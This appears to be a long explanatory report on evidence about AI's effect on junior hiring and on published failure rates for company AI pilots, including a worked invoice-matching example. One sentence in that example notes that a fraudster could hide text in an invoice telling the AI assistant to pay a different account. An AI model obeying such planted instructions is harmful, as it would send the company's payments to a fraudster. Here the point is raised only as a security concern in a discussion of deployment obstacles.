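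Other data also show weaker hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a study by Tucker that found, in US government data, less hiring of young workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of these trends may have begun earlier. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain.

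Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found wider effects using an exposure score that changes as AI improves. They described five stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that work independently, and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at each stage. The exposure of customer service representatives, for example, rose from around 50% with early language models to over 80% with models that can reason step by step.

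They then compared these scores with data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Between the winter of 2022–2023 and the winter of 2024–2025, occupations whose exposure rose more had falling employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours. Unemployment rose mainly in the first year, and employment fell mainly in the second. The effects were stronger for workers under 30 and also for those over 50, although the older group did fine in the payroll records.

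Comparing each occupation with its own past removes permanent differences between occupations, but not trends already under way, such as the end of the pandemic boom. The CPS is also not designed to represent individual occupations, so Dominski and Lee had to drop occupations with few respondents. Their results are a reason to look at working hours as well as jobs, but they are weaker evidence about AI than the payroll records.

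### Firms that adopted AI

If AI is causing the fall in hiring, hiring should have fallen more at firms that use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linking their answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

Workers who used chatbots saw no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which fits the idea that jobs can change a good deal before pay or hours do.

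Employment of young workers did fall in several exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, adoption could explain a fall of at most:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

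The share actually fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, so this kind of adoption can explain at most a quarter of the fall.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, but it has important gaps. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work, so the comparison is between workplaces that encouraged AI use more or less, rather than between workplaces with and without AI. A firm might also stop hiring beginners before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do long office projects. More recently, Bergeaud and colleagues found that French firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. That result covers workers of all ages, so these firms may still have hired fewer young people.

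### Small effects that national figures can miss

Several US studies have found little or no change in employment in exposed occupations as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the share of workers in each occupation. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, an article by its researchers published by Brookings, reported a broadly stable labor market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's June 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

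Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey to compare workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with workers who had no exposure. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They also found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations.

But there was a possible effect on hiring. Each month, about 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

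Hiring in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment in them. If an accounts department doesn't replace a junior clerk who leaves, the graduate who would have got the job might work in a café, stay in an old job or go back to college, and none of these counts as unemployment. A graduate who keeps searching for a first job is unemployed, but there is no previous occupation for the CPS to record, so they aren't counted among unemployed bookkeeping clerks.

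The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022. If they held the same share of jobs in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 1.4% of those jobs:

0.074 × 0.19 ≈ 0.014

If half of the people who missed out were then counted as unemployed in an exposed occupation, unemployment there would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 point, so their test could miss this rise. The occupational mix is even less sensitive, because hiring an experienced programmer instead of a beginner leaves the number of programmers the same.

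The studies differ a lot in how small an effect they could detect:

| Study | What it measures | Approximate size of effect it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at ages 22 to 25, most against least exposed fifth | 7 percentage points without adjustments, 11 with all three |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment in highly exposed occupations | 1 percentage point |
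| Massenkoff and McCrory | Young workers' rate of starting exposed jobs | 14% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours of chatbot users | 2% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Young workers' share of jobs at workplaces that encourage chatbots | A third of a percentage point |

If unemployment in exposed occupations had doubled from 3% to 6%, a rise comparable to the national one in the 2007–2009 recession, it would have been obvious in the CPS. So the surveys rule out a collapse in office employment, but not the fall in junior hiring that the payroll records show. Kaymak finds that unemployment has now risen more in exposed occupations. The effect may have grown, or it may be easier to see with a different exposure measure and newer data.

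Layoffs may have started to matter too, at least in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks job losses through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs. Claims are a good way to detect layoffs, but they would generally miss graduates who never got a first job.

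### What executives report and expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives directly. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years. The average reported effects were tiny:

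| Country | Reported effect, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Germany | +0.07% | Smaller than in Britain or the US |
| Australia | +0.32% | Smaller than in Britain or the US |

These averages are rough because executives chose among five answers, such as a fall of less than 5%, and the researchers assigned a number to each. An executive whose 300-person firm took on two fewer graduates might reasonably answer "no impact". The answers also don't match the exposure ratings well. In Britain, hotels and restaurants reported one of the largest falls, though their work is mostly physical. Some executives may have been thinking of robots, or crediting AI with cuts that had other causes.

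Across the four countries, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs. The researchers asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them. Hiring fewer people accounted for about two-thirds of the expected reduction. If these firms follow through, the cuts will again fall mainly on people looking for work, and may be slow to appear in unemployment figures by occupation.

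## How many company AI pilots fail, and by what count?

About half of company AI pilots seem to stop before production, judging by the best survey that asked directly. The well-known 95% figure is not a pilot failure rate, although many newspapers reported it as one. Published failure rates range from 20% to 95%, largely because "failure" can mean several things.

Suppose that firms began 100 pilots of invoice-matching tools a year ago, with these invented results:

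| What happened | Pilots |
|---|---|
| The firm abandoned the pilot | 30 |
| The pilot is still running as a trial | 25 |
| In production, with no measurable return | 15 |
| In production, with a smaller return than the firm hoped for | 15 |
| In production, with the return the firm hoped for | 15 |

A journalist could report any of four figures as the failure rate for company AI pilots. Firms abandoned 30% of the pilots. A larger share, 55%, have not entered production, because that count includes pilots that are still running. The share without a measurable return is 70%, and the share that fell short of the firms' hopes is 85%.

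The failure rate also depends on whether you count pilots or firms. If 20 firms had each run five of these pilots, every firm could have at least two tools in production, and the share of firms with none would be zero.

Reaching production doesn't guarantee use, either. In *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, Bojinov (2023) describes a data analysis tool that his team launched inside LinkedIn. In early experiments it cut analysis time from days to a few hours, but few people used it after launch. A count of projects that reached production would include it as a success.

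### Where the 95% comes from

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025, came from Project NANDA, a group with roots at MIT. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They begin their summary by claiming that 95% of organizations were getting zero return.

The number seems to come from a single chart of how far organizations had got with two kinds of tool. The last column below, which is not in the chart, divides the share of organizations that succeeded by the share that ran a pilot.

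| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% figure covers every organization outside the 5% in the bottom row, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. Among the organizations that did pilot one, about three-quarters did not succeed.

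For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues calculate the share of pilots that led to implementation, and report about 83% (presumably from unrounded numbers). For task-specific tools, they don't calculate this share and instead write of a "95% failure rate". The same calculation would have given a failure rate of 75%.

Even the 25% is a share of organizations, not pilots, so a company with one success in ten attempts counts as a success. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organization had launched since January 2024 and how many it now used at scale. The answers would have given a success rate for pilots, but the report does not include them.

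The number of companies is also very small. Challapally and colleagues say that the chart relies on individual interviews and that sample sizes vary by category. If the chart includes all 52 organizations, 5% is two or three companies and 20% is ten or eleven. Three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%, and three out of ten with a rate of about 7% to 65%. Those ranges assume a random sample, but these organizations had agreed to talk about their AI projects, so they may have been more adventurous or more cautious than average.

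### What counted as success

The report defines success in more than one way. In the chart, it means a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means only use beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. The summary says only that 5% "reached production".

Timing also counted against slower projects. The research ended in June 2025, and large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full implementation, so one that began a pilot in October 2024 would usually still have been working on it. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that their six-month observation period may understate success.

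The 5% figure does not fit well with the report's other numbers. The report also gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools developed with outside partners and 33% for tools built in-house. Any average of those two rates would be at least 33%, which is above both 25% and 5%.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, published the best-known criticism within days of the first headlines. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, wrote that he had read the document several times and still could not tell where the 95% came from. He made three main objections:

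- The 5% in the chart concerns custom tools only, which is much narrower than all use of generative AI.
- Falling short of a marked and sustained effect is not the same as getting zero return.
- The interviewers asked whether organizations had seen a measurable return from any generative AI project. If 95% had said no, one would expect the report to say so, but it gives no results for that question.

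Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report. He also pointed out that a bad study reporting that pilots fail is not evidence that they succeed, and some later critics were less careful about this. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, did much to publicize the 25% figure, but also said that a quarter of custom AI applications quickly turn a profit. The chart doesn't support that, because it counts organizations rather than applications, and a gain in productivity was enough to qualify, even without a profit.

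### The authors' interest, and the reply

The NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture) project develops infrastructure that lets AI agents find one another and work together. *The GenAI Divide* concludes that company AI tools fail mainly because they do not learn or remember, recommends agents as the remedy, and names NANDA among the systems that will help. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on AI agents in some capacity, and the report doesn't disclose this as a conflict of interest.

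Readers could find the connection in the acknowledgments, which name Project NANDA and describe what it builds, but most saw the number presented as an MIT finding, without that context. The authors' interest gives them a reason to prefer the interpretation that existing tools fail almost everywhere, though it doesn't make their interviews wrong.

The report's two academic authors did not answer written questions about their method. In December 2025, MIT's media office said that MIT investigators had been involved in the report, which it described as unpublished and not peer-reviewed.

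### How the press changed it

Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune article published on August 18, 2025, gave 95% in its headline as the share of generative AI pilots that were failing. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) lists similar headlines from Forbes and Inc. The claim about pilots came from the MIT NANDA report's own summary, which says that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", although the report's chart does not measure pilots or whether they produced millions in value.

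Three days later, Fortune (2025) also reported a larger sample, describing interviews with 150 executives and a survey of 350 employees, whereas the report listed 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Few readers could check these figures, because the report was at first available only by request through an online form. Werbach requested a copy this way but did not receive one.

The interviews support only the modest finding that, in early 2025, few of the organizations had a specialized AI tool that someone there credited with a large and lasting effect. That is plausible for the AI of 2024, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger systems that firms have piloted since.

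### "More than 80%"

Another popular figure is that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. People usually credit it to *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND. As ITPro notes, the 80% came from earlier research that RAND cited. RAND's own researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail and didn't measure a failure rate.

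Bojinov had already written in late 2023 that "some estimates" put the failure rate of AI projects as high as 80%, almost double the rate for corporate IT projects a decade earlier. He named no source and did not define failure. The estimate therefore predates most generative AI projects and comes from a time when companies usually had to train their own models.

An even older figure, 85%, seems to come from a misreading. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2018 that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Articles then reported that 85% of projects fail to deliver. But Gartner's figure was a forecast, and a system that makes some biased decisions can stay in production for years.

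The 80% failure figure has changed further as others have repeated it. A Milwaukee School of Engineering page says that AI projects fail at twice the rate of IT projects that "do employ AI", which must be a slip. The business site MyBusinessFuture credits RAND with a figure of 80.3% and splits it into 33.8% of projects abandoned before production, 28.4% that went live without the expected value and 18.1% that never recovered their costs. The categories are useful, but RAND's 65 interviews about the causes of failure could not have produced these percentages.

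### How many pilots do firms abandon?

The best evidence on abandonment comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which asked about that outcome directly. In October and November 2024, the company's 451 Research unit surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. It asked those whose organizations had AI in production or proof of concept what percentage of their proof-of-concept AI projects "are abandoned before production".

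Surveyed companies said they had abandoned an average of 46% of their AI projects, and 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Press reports mix up the two figures. Fortune, for example, reported that firms had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, which is close to the correct 46% only by coincidence. The 42% is a share of companies, and the question covered all kinds of AI.

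In its first summary, in May, S&P Global (2025) described the 46% as projects scrapped between proof of concept and "broad adoption". A tool that one department uses every day is in production but may never be broadly adopted. The later description is accurate because the survey asked only about production.

The jump from 17% to 42% is too large to be sampling error, but it probably overstates the underlying change. A company that went from abandoning 45% of its projects to abandoning 55% would cross the threshold. The answers are also individual employees' estimates, given "to the best of your knowledge", and few people at a large company know about every pilot. The survey is now two years old, although articles often date the figures to 2025, when S&P published them.

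S&P Global sells its research, and the chipmaker AMD has republished the findings on its own site. A rising abandonment rate seems unlikely to help either company sell anything, so commercial bias seems a smaller worry here than it is for the 95% figure.

A higher figure, 88%, is attributed to two different sources. Fortune credits the consulting firm Capgemini, whose 2023 research put the share of AI pilots that did not reach production at 88%. Others attribute the figure to the market research firm IDC, which worked with the computer maker Lenovo and reported in 2025 that four of every 33 proofs of concept had gone into production, meaning 88% had not. A pilot that hasn't reached production may still be running, so the abandonment rate could be much lower than 88%.

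In Deloitte's 2026 survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, 25% said that their organization had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. Here too, some press reports confuse pilots with companies, giving the 25% as the share of pilots that reach production rather than as a share of companies.

This doesn't show what share of experiments reached production. If a quarter of companies had moved exactly 40% and the rest none, the average would be 10%. If a quarter had moved all of them and the rest just under 40%, it would be almost 55%:

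0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55

S&P's result is compatible with the upper part of this range. If firms abandon 46% of their projects, at most 54% reach production.

### Did Gartner's forecasts come true?

Gartner, which sells advice to IT departments, predicted in July 2024 that firms would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner later put the share at more than half, according to MyBusinessFuture. The forecast was therefore right, though "at least 30%" was an easy threshold to meet and seems to have been well below the actual share. Gartner was assessing its own forecast, but S&P's figure of 46% also suggests a rate above 30%.

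According to MyBusinessFuture, a second forecast says that firms will cancel 60% of AI projects by the end of 2026 because of inadequate data. Gartner predicted only that organizations would abandon 60% of the projects that lacked suitable data, which could be a small or large share of all AI projects. The deadline is only weeks away, but the forecast will be hard to check because someone would first have to sort projects by the quality of their data. Gartner also predicted in 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40% of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027, but it's too early to judge that forecast.

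In April 2026 Gartner published figures on a different outcome, whether AI projects in IT infrastructure delivered the promised return. Only 28% did, and about 20% failed outright. The rest, just over half, must have delivered something but less than promised. Counting that middle group as failures raises the failure rate from about 20% to 72%.

### Surveys that report success

Two months after the 95% headlines, a survey from Wharton and the consulting firm GBK Collective seemed to show the opposite, with 75% of companies already seeing a positive return on generative AI. Romero (2025) compares the two findings in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*.

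Both results can be true of the same company. If an accounts department gives all its staff a chatbot and they write emails faster, its manager could fairly report a positive return to Wharton. The company would still be in NANDA's 95%, because it has no task-specific tool with a marked effect.

S&P's survey produced both kinds of headline from one set of respondents. Most companies that used generative AI reported a positive effect on revenue growth (76%), cost management (74%) and risk management (70%). But 46% said that it had no "strong positive impact" on any of seven goals, which also included efficiency and customer satisfaction. Another 19% reported a strong effect on most of the seven, which leaves 35% with a strong effect on a few. (This 46% has nothing to do with the 46% of projects abandoned before production, though the two are easy to confuse.)

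S&P's survey results look disappointing when only "strong" positive effects count, but they are similar to Wharton's when any positive effect counts. The shares reporting any positive effect had fallen by four or five percentage points since the previous year, although many people had expected results to improve as the technology matured.

According to Spanforge, a software vendor, a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey found that only 39% of organizations reported any financial effect from AI at the level of the whole company. The time AI saves in one department can be too small to notice in the company's results.

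Surveys of executives are biased toward success, because many executives chose the tools or approved the budget, and most people dislike admitting that they wasted money. A survey of firms that use AI also leaves out those that tried it and gave up. Even honest respondents may misjudge the benefit. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. Wharton surveyed about 800 managers at large US companies, but a larger sample would not reduce any of these problems.

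Good news can also serve commercial interests. The full Wharton report is *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025), and Korst is a partner at GBK and a former Microsoft executive. Consultants who sell help for failing projects can profit from bad news.

The gap between 75% and 5% probably has more to do with the definition of success, and the choice to count organizations that had never run a pilot, than with optimism among executives. Challapally and colleagues also relied largely on executives, so optimism can't explain the whole gap.

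### The figures side by side

The shares in this table count successes in some rows and failures in others, as in the original sources.

| Source | Figure | Outcome | Unit | Sample and date | What the source sells or builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | 95% | No marked, lasting effect from a task-specific tool, or never tried one | Organizations | Up to 52 interviews, January–June 2025 | AI agent infrastructure |
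| The same, recalculated | About 75% | No marked, lasting effect after a pilot | Organizations that ran a pilot | About 10 | AI agent infrastructure |
| RAND | Over 80% | "Failure", undefined | Projects | None; cited from earlier work | Nonprofit research |
| S&P Global | 46% | Abandoned before production | AI projects in proof of concept | 1,006 people, late 2024 | Research and data |
| S&P Global | 42% | Abandoned most projects before production | Companies | 1,006 people, late 2024 | Research and data |
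| S&P Global | 46% | No strong benefit for any goal | Companies using generative AI | 932 people, late 2024 | Research and data |
| Capgemini | 88% | Did not reach production | Pilots | 2023 | Consulting |
| IDC and Lenovo | 88% | Did not reach production | Proofs of concept | 2025 | Market research; computers |
| Deloitte | 25% | Moved at least 40% of experiments into production | Companies | 3,235 leaders, 2025 | Consulting |
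| Gartner | Over 50% | Abandoned after proof of concept | Generative AI projects | By end of 2025 | Advice on IT |
| Gartner | 28% | Delivered the promised return | AI projects in IT infrastructure | April 2026 | Advice on IT |
| McKinsey | 39% | Any effect at company level | Organizations | 1,993 respondents, 2025 | Consulting |
| Wharton and GBK | 75% | Positive return | Companies | About 800 managers, 2025 | Teaching; consulting |

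S&P's 46% is the best of these figures for the share of pilots that firms abandon, because the survey question is published, the sample is known and the figure measures one clear outcome. The figures for returns are all weaker. They depend on what respondents remember and are willing to say, and nobody has checked them against company accounts.

### Do other IT projects do better?

The claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects depends on which IT projects they are compared with and what counts as failure. In the mid-1990s, The Standish Group, a firm that researches IT projects, surveyed 365 IT managers about 8,380 software applications. It classed 16.2% of projects as successful, 31.1% as canceled and 52.7% as "challenged", meaning finished but late, over budget or missing features.

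The failure rate in that survey is 31% if only canceled projects count and 84% if challenged ones do too. An AI failure rate of 80% is close to the broader figure but more than twice the narrower one. Nobody has defined failure for the AI figure, so there is no way to tell which comparison is fair.

Other estimates for software are much lower than S&P's 46% for AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* uses 5% as a cautious estimate of the share of projects abandoned before or shortly after delivery. Its author, an IT consultant, puts the share at 15% to 20% for projects with budgets of $10 million or more.

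Large IT projects also commonly work but return less than hoped. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* estimates that they run 45% over budget on average and deliver 56% less value than predicted.

None of these comparisons is quite fair to AI pilots. The older studies mostly cover projects that a company had already decided to build, and canceling one usually means discarding a lot of work. A pilot is supposed to come before that decision. Comparing AI pilots with pilots of other software would make more sense, but the well-known IT figures don't report pilots separately.

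Abandoning a pilot can even be the right result. Suppose a firm has ten ideas for AI tools, three of which are worth building, and each costs $150,000 to build. Building all ten would cost $1.5 million. If the firm instead spends $20,000 on a pilot of each and then builds the three that work, it pays:

10 × $20,000 + 3 × $150,000 = $650,000

The firm has saved $850,000, although it would appear in a survey as having abandoned 70% of its pilots. But if each pilot had cost $105,000 or more, the firm would have done no better than if it had built everything.

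They also have to stop early. Bojinov and his colleagues reanalyzed a two-week Netflix experiment and found that a continuous monitoring method would have ended it after one day. Similarly, a company could drop an invoice-matching tool within a week if clerks were spending longer correcting its output than they used to spend matching invoices.

The published abandonment rates don't show how many pilots ended because they exposed a bad idea. They count a $20,000 pilot that did so together with one that ran for a year and stopped because the manager who wanted it had left, even though the second pilot would have taught the firm almost nothing about the tool.

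## Why do pilots stop before production?

Some pilots stop because the AI makes too many mistakes. Others stop because the firm chose the wrong problem, has messy records, can't connect the AI to its old software, or can't tell whether the system is worth its cost. Better models help a lot with mistakes but much less with most of the other problems. Nobody has good figures for how much each cause matters, because nearly all the evidence comes from people explaining afterwards what went wrong.

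### One pilot, from demonstration to live use

Suppose a manufacturer receives 100,000 supplier invoices a year. A vendor demonstrates an AI assistant that reads an invoice, finds the matching order and prepares the payment. It gets all 50 sample invoices right, and the managers approve a pilot.

A manufacturer might use AI to match invoices faster, hoping to pay suppliers sooner. But if invoices spend most of their time waiting for a department head's approval, faster matching will hardly help. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, an article about RAND's 2024 study, gives a similar example, in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price that earns the best margin, but developers who don't know this may build a system that finds the price that sells the most items. Computer Weekly's *Enterprises that succeed in agentic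 AI start by ‘reimagining’ business process* (2026) reports a study by Pega, a workflow software company, which found that firms that succeed with AI agents start by rethinking how the work is done. For the manufacturer, that might mean changing the approval rule before buying any AI.

The assistant also needs good data. The vendor's samples came with tidy orders, but the company's own records may list one supplier under three names and omit changes that a buyer agreed by phone. Some of the information it needs may never have been recorded. One of RAND's examples is an online shop that logged which links customers clicked but not which other items were on the screen. An accounts system can have a similar gap if it stores the amount paid but not why the clerk changed it.

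The assistant ran on the vendor's screen in the demonstration, but in live use it has to enter payments in the company's accounting software, which may be decades old. Some of the engineers RAND interviewed had seen models that worked in testing but could not run on the company's live systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of language models in business, cites a large industry survey in which connecting to old systems and controlling data were major technical obstacles.

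Then the unusual invoices arrive. Suppose 1% of invoices are credit notes, which reduce what the company owes. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is about 61%:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 1,000 of these cases will come up in a year of live use of the assistant. Fixing such cases tends to take longer than building the first version. *AI Engineering Anti-Patterns*, a set of notes on a talk by the AI engineer Chip Huyen, describes a team that reached 80% accuracy in one month and needed another month to reach 90%.

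The company has to test the assistant much more thoroughly before it goes live. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that demonstrations and approval tests measure different things. One correct answer in a demonstration to a friendly audience doesn't show whether the tool would give the same answer twice, whether the evidence it cites exists, or whether it can detect its own errors.

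Testing for rare errors also requires many cases. To be 95% confident that the assistant gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong, the company would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen invoices and find no errors. At two minutes each, this would take 100 hours. An error rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100 wrong invoices a year.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found a similar problem in software engineering, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At four of the companies, interviewees described AI agents that could do more in experiments than the company used in production. One of the barriers was that agents' output varies from run to run and companies had no settled way to certify them as fit for use. Certifying agents is probably harder still in an accounts department, which has nothing like the automated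 tests that programmers run on their code.

Security and legal staff also have concerns. The assistant can see suppliers' bank details, and a fraudster could hide text in an invoice that tells it to pay a different account. Someone has to decide which payments it may prepare without human review, and who bears the loss if one goes wrong. Martin (2026), in *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*, reports that 67% of organizations struggle with data security and access controls for AI. The figure comes from a survey of 850 executives by Denodo, which sells data management software. The survey doesn't show how often a security review ends a pilot.

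Running costs are easy to miss in a pilot. If an AI assistant processes 500 invoices, the total is $250 at $0.50 each and $750 at $1.50 each, a difference hardly anyone would notice. At 100,000 invoices a year, the totals are $50,000 and $150,000. The assistant could triple its cost per invoice by rereading long email threads or retrying failed steps.

*Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey suggesting that firms find these costs hard to predict. The research firm 3GEM surveyed 1,000 IT decision-makers in Britain, the United States and Germany in July and August 2026 for SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting applications, data and AI agents. While 81% of respondents said they could accurately measure what an individual agent costs, only 42% said they could accurately forecast future spending. Some 64% reported moderate or significant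 overspending on agents.

Somebody also has to fund and maintain the system. An innovation team may pay for the pilot, but the accounts department would need to budget for it every year and have someone ready to fix it when a supplier changes its invoice format. RAND advises leaders to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year, because many leaders expect AI projects to take weeks. In the SnapLogic survey, 88% said responsibility for agent budgets was clear. This suggests that somebody is usually responsible for the budget, although IT managers were partly rating their own work. A clear budget holder may still have nobody to maintain the system.

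Finally, the clerks have to use it. If they don't trust the assistant, they may match every invoice again by hand, and the company pays for the work twice. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, showing that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. Only about 2% use AI enough for ActivTrak to consider it a consistent part of how they work. But time spent in a tool is a poor measure for an assistant like this one, which is most useful when it runs in the background and nobody has to open it.

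### RAND's five root causes

RAND's report is the most cited study of why AI projects fail. The 65 people its researchers interviewed each had at least five years' experience of building AI models. The report names five root causes:

1. **Misunderstanding the problem.** People misunderstand or fail to communicate what the AI is supposed to solve. TechSpot describes this as the most common cause.
2. **Not enough suitable data.** The organization lacks the data it needs to train a good model.
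3. **Chasing new technology.** The organization cares more about using the latest methods than about solving the problem. One interviewee's teams had to apply AI to data that a few if-then rules could have handled.
4. **Weak infrastructure.** The organization lacks the systems or staff to manage its data and put a finished model into use.
5. **Problems that are too hard.** AI cannot do what leaders expect of it, sometimes because salespeople have promised too much.

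Some of the causes on this list apply less now than when it was written. The second applies to firms that train their own models, which few need to do for invoices in 2026. A ready-made model still needs accurate records, though, so bad data can stop a project later. The fifth cause should apply to fewer problems each year. Misunderstanding the problem has little to do with the technology, so that finding is probably still useful.

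Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management roles, so the ranking may lean toward blaming leaders. An engineer who built an accurate model that nobody used will naturally think that someone else asked for the wrong thing. Some of the 65 interviewees worked in academia, and RAND reports their problems, such as pressure to publish, separately. The evidence about companies therefore comes from a smaller group.

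### Did tools fail because they could not learn?

*The GenAI Divide*, the NANDA report behind the 95% figure, instead describes the core barrier as "learning", meaning that most AI tools don't retain feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. Challapally and colleagues also say that tools fit badly into people's daily work.

Some of their interviews support this. A corporate lawyer said that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. About two-thirds of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback. In the invoice pilot, a clerk who has to correct the same supplier's name every Monday will soon stop using the assistant.

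But the report's other results fit the explanation poorly. Executives and users rated how often they met five barriers, and poor memory wasn't one of them. Unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, and concerns about output quality came second. Challapally and colleagues interpret the ratings as symptoms of poor memory, arguing that people resist tools that don't adapt, which is possible but not shown by the ratings.

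General chatbots are a bigger problem for the theory. According to the report, they also forgot context and did not learn, yet most organizations that piloted them went on to implement them. A weakness that both kinds of tool shared can't explain why the specialized ones did so much worse. The same lawyer complained that her firm's $50,000 contract analysis tool was rigid. She preferred ChatGPT because its output was better and she could guide it.

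The interviewers may also have encouraged complaints about memory. Their list of questions included whether tools adapted to users' workflow "or feel static", and whether the tools had improved from feedback. These are reasonable questions, but they make memory more likely to come up than a topic that isn't on the list.

Elsewhere, the report calls organizational design the "dominant barrier" without reconciling this with the claim about learning. It also says in the summary that regulation isn't the core barrier, but lists regulatory constraints in the appendix among the factors it did not fully address.

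The claim about workflow is better supported. Buyers complained that vendors did not understand their approvals or data flows, and that nobody would use a tool that didn't connect to existing software. Tools that needed little set-up did well, while those that needed extensive customization often stalled at the pilot stage.

Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, uses "learning gap" in nearly the opposite sense from the report, to mean that people and organizations had failed to learn how to use the tools. A manager might respond to the article by paying for staff training, but to the report by buying different software.

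### Explanations without a comparison group

RAND and NANDA both asked people to explain failures after they happened. Such accounts help identify possible causes but are poor for ranking them. The engineers RAND asked mostly blamed leaders, while the executives and users NANDA asked put reluctant users and weak output first.

Researchers can't tell from interviews about failed projects alone whether messy data contributed to the failures, because successful projects may have had the same problem. If 60% of failed projects and 60% of successful ones had equally messy data, the data wouldn't explain why some failed. People also remember a project differently once they know how it ended, and a manager may find it easier to blame the data than to admit that the idea was bad.

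Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a study that avoids part of this problem. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent October 2019 to December 2023 alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company. They watched AI projects as they happened, including some whose outcome nobody yet knew. According to The Stack, projects did better when they had clear leadership, a narrow scope, good communication with the employees who would use the tool, and similar benefits for all of those employees.

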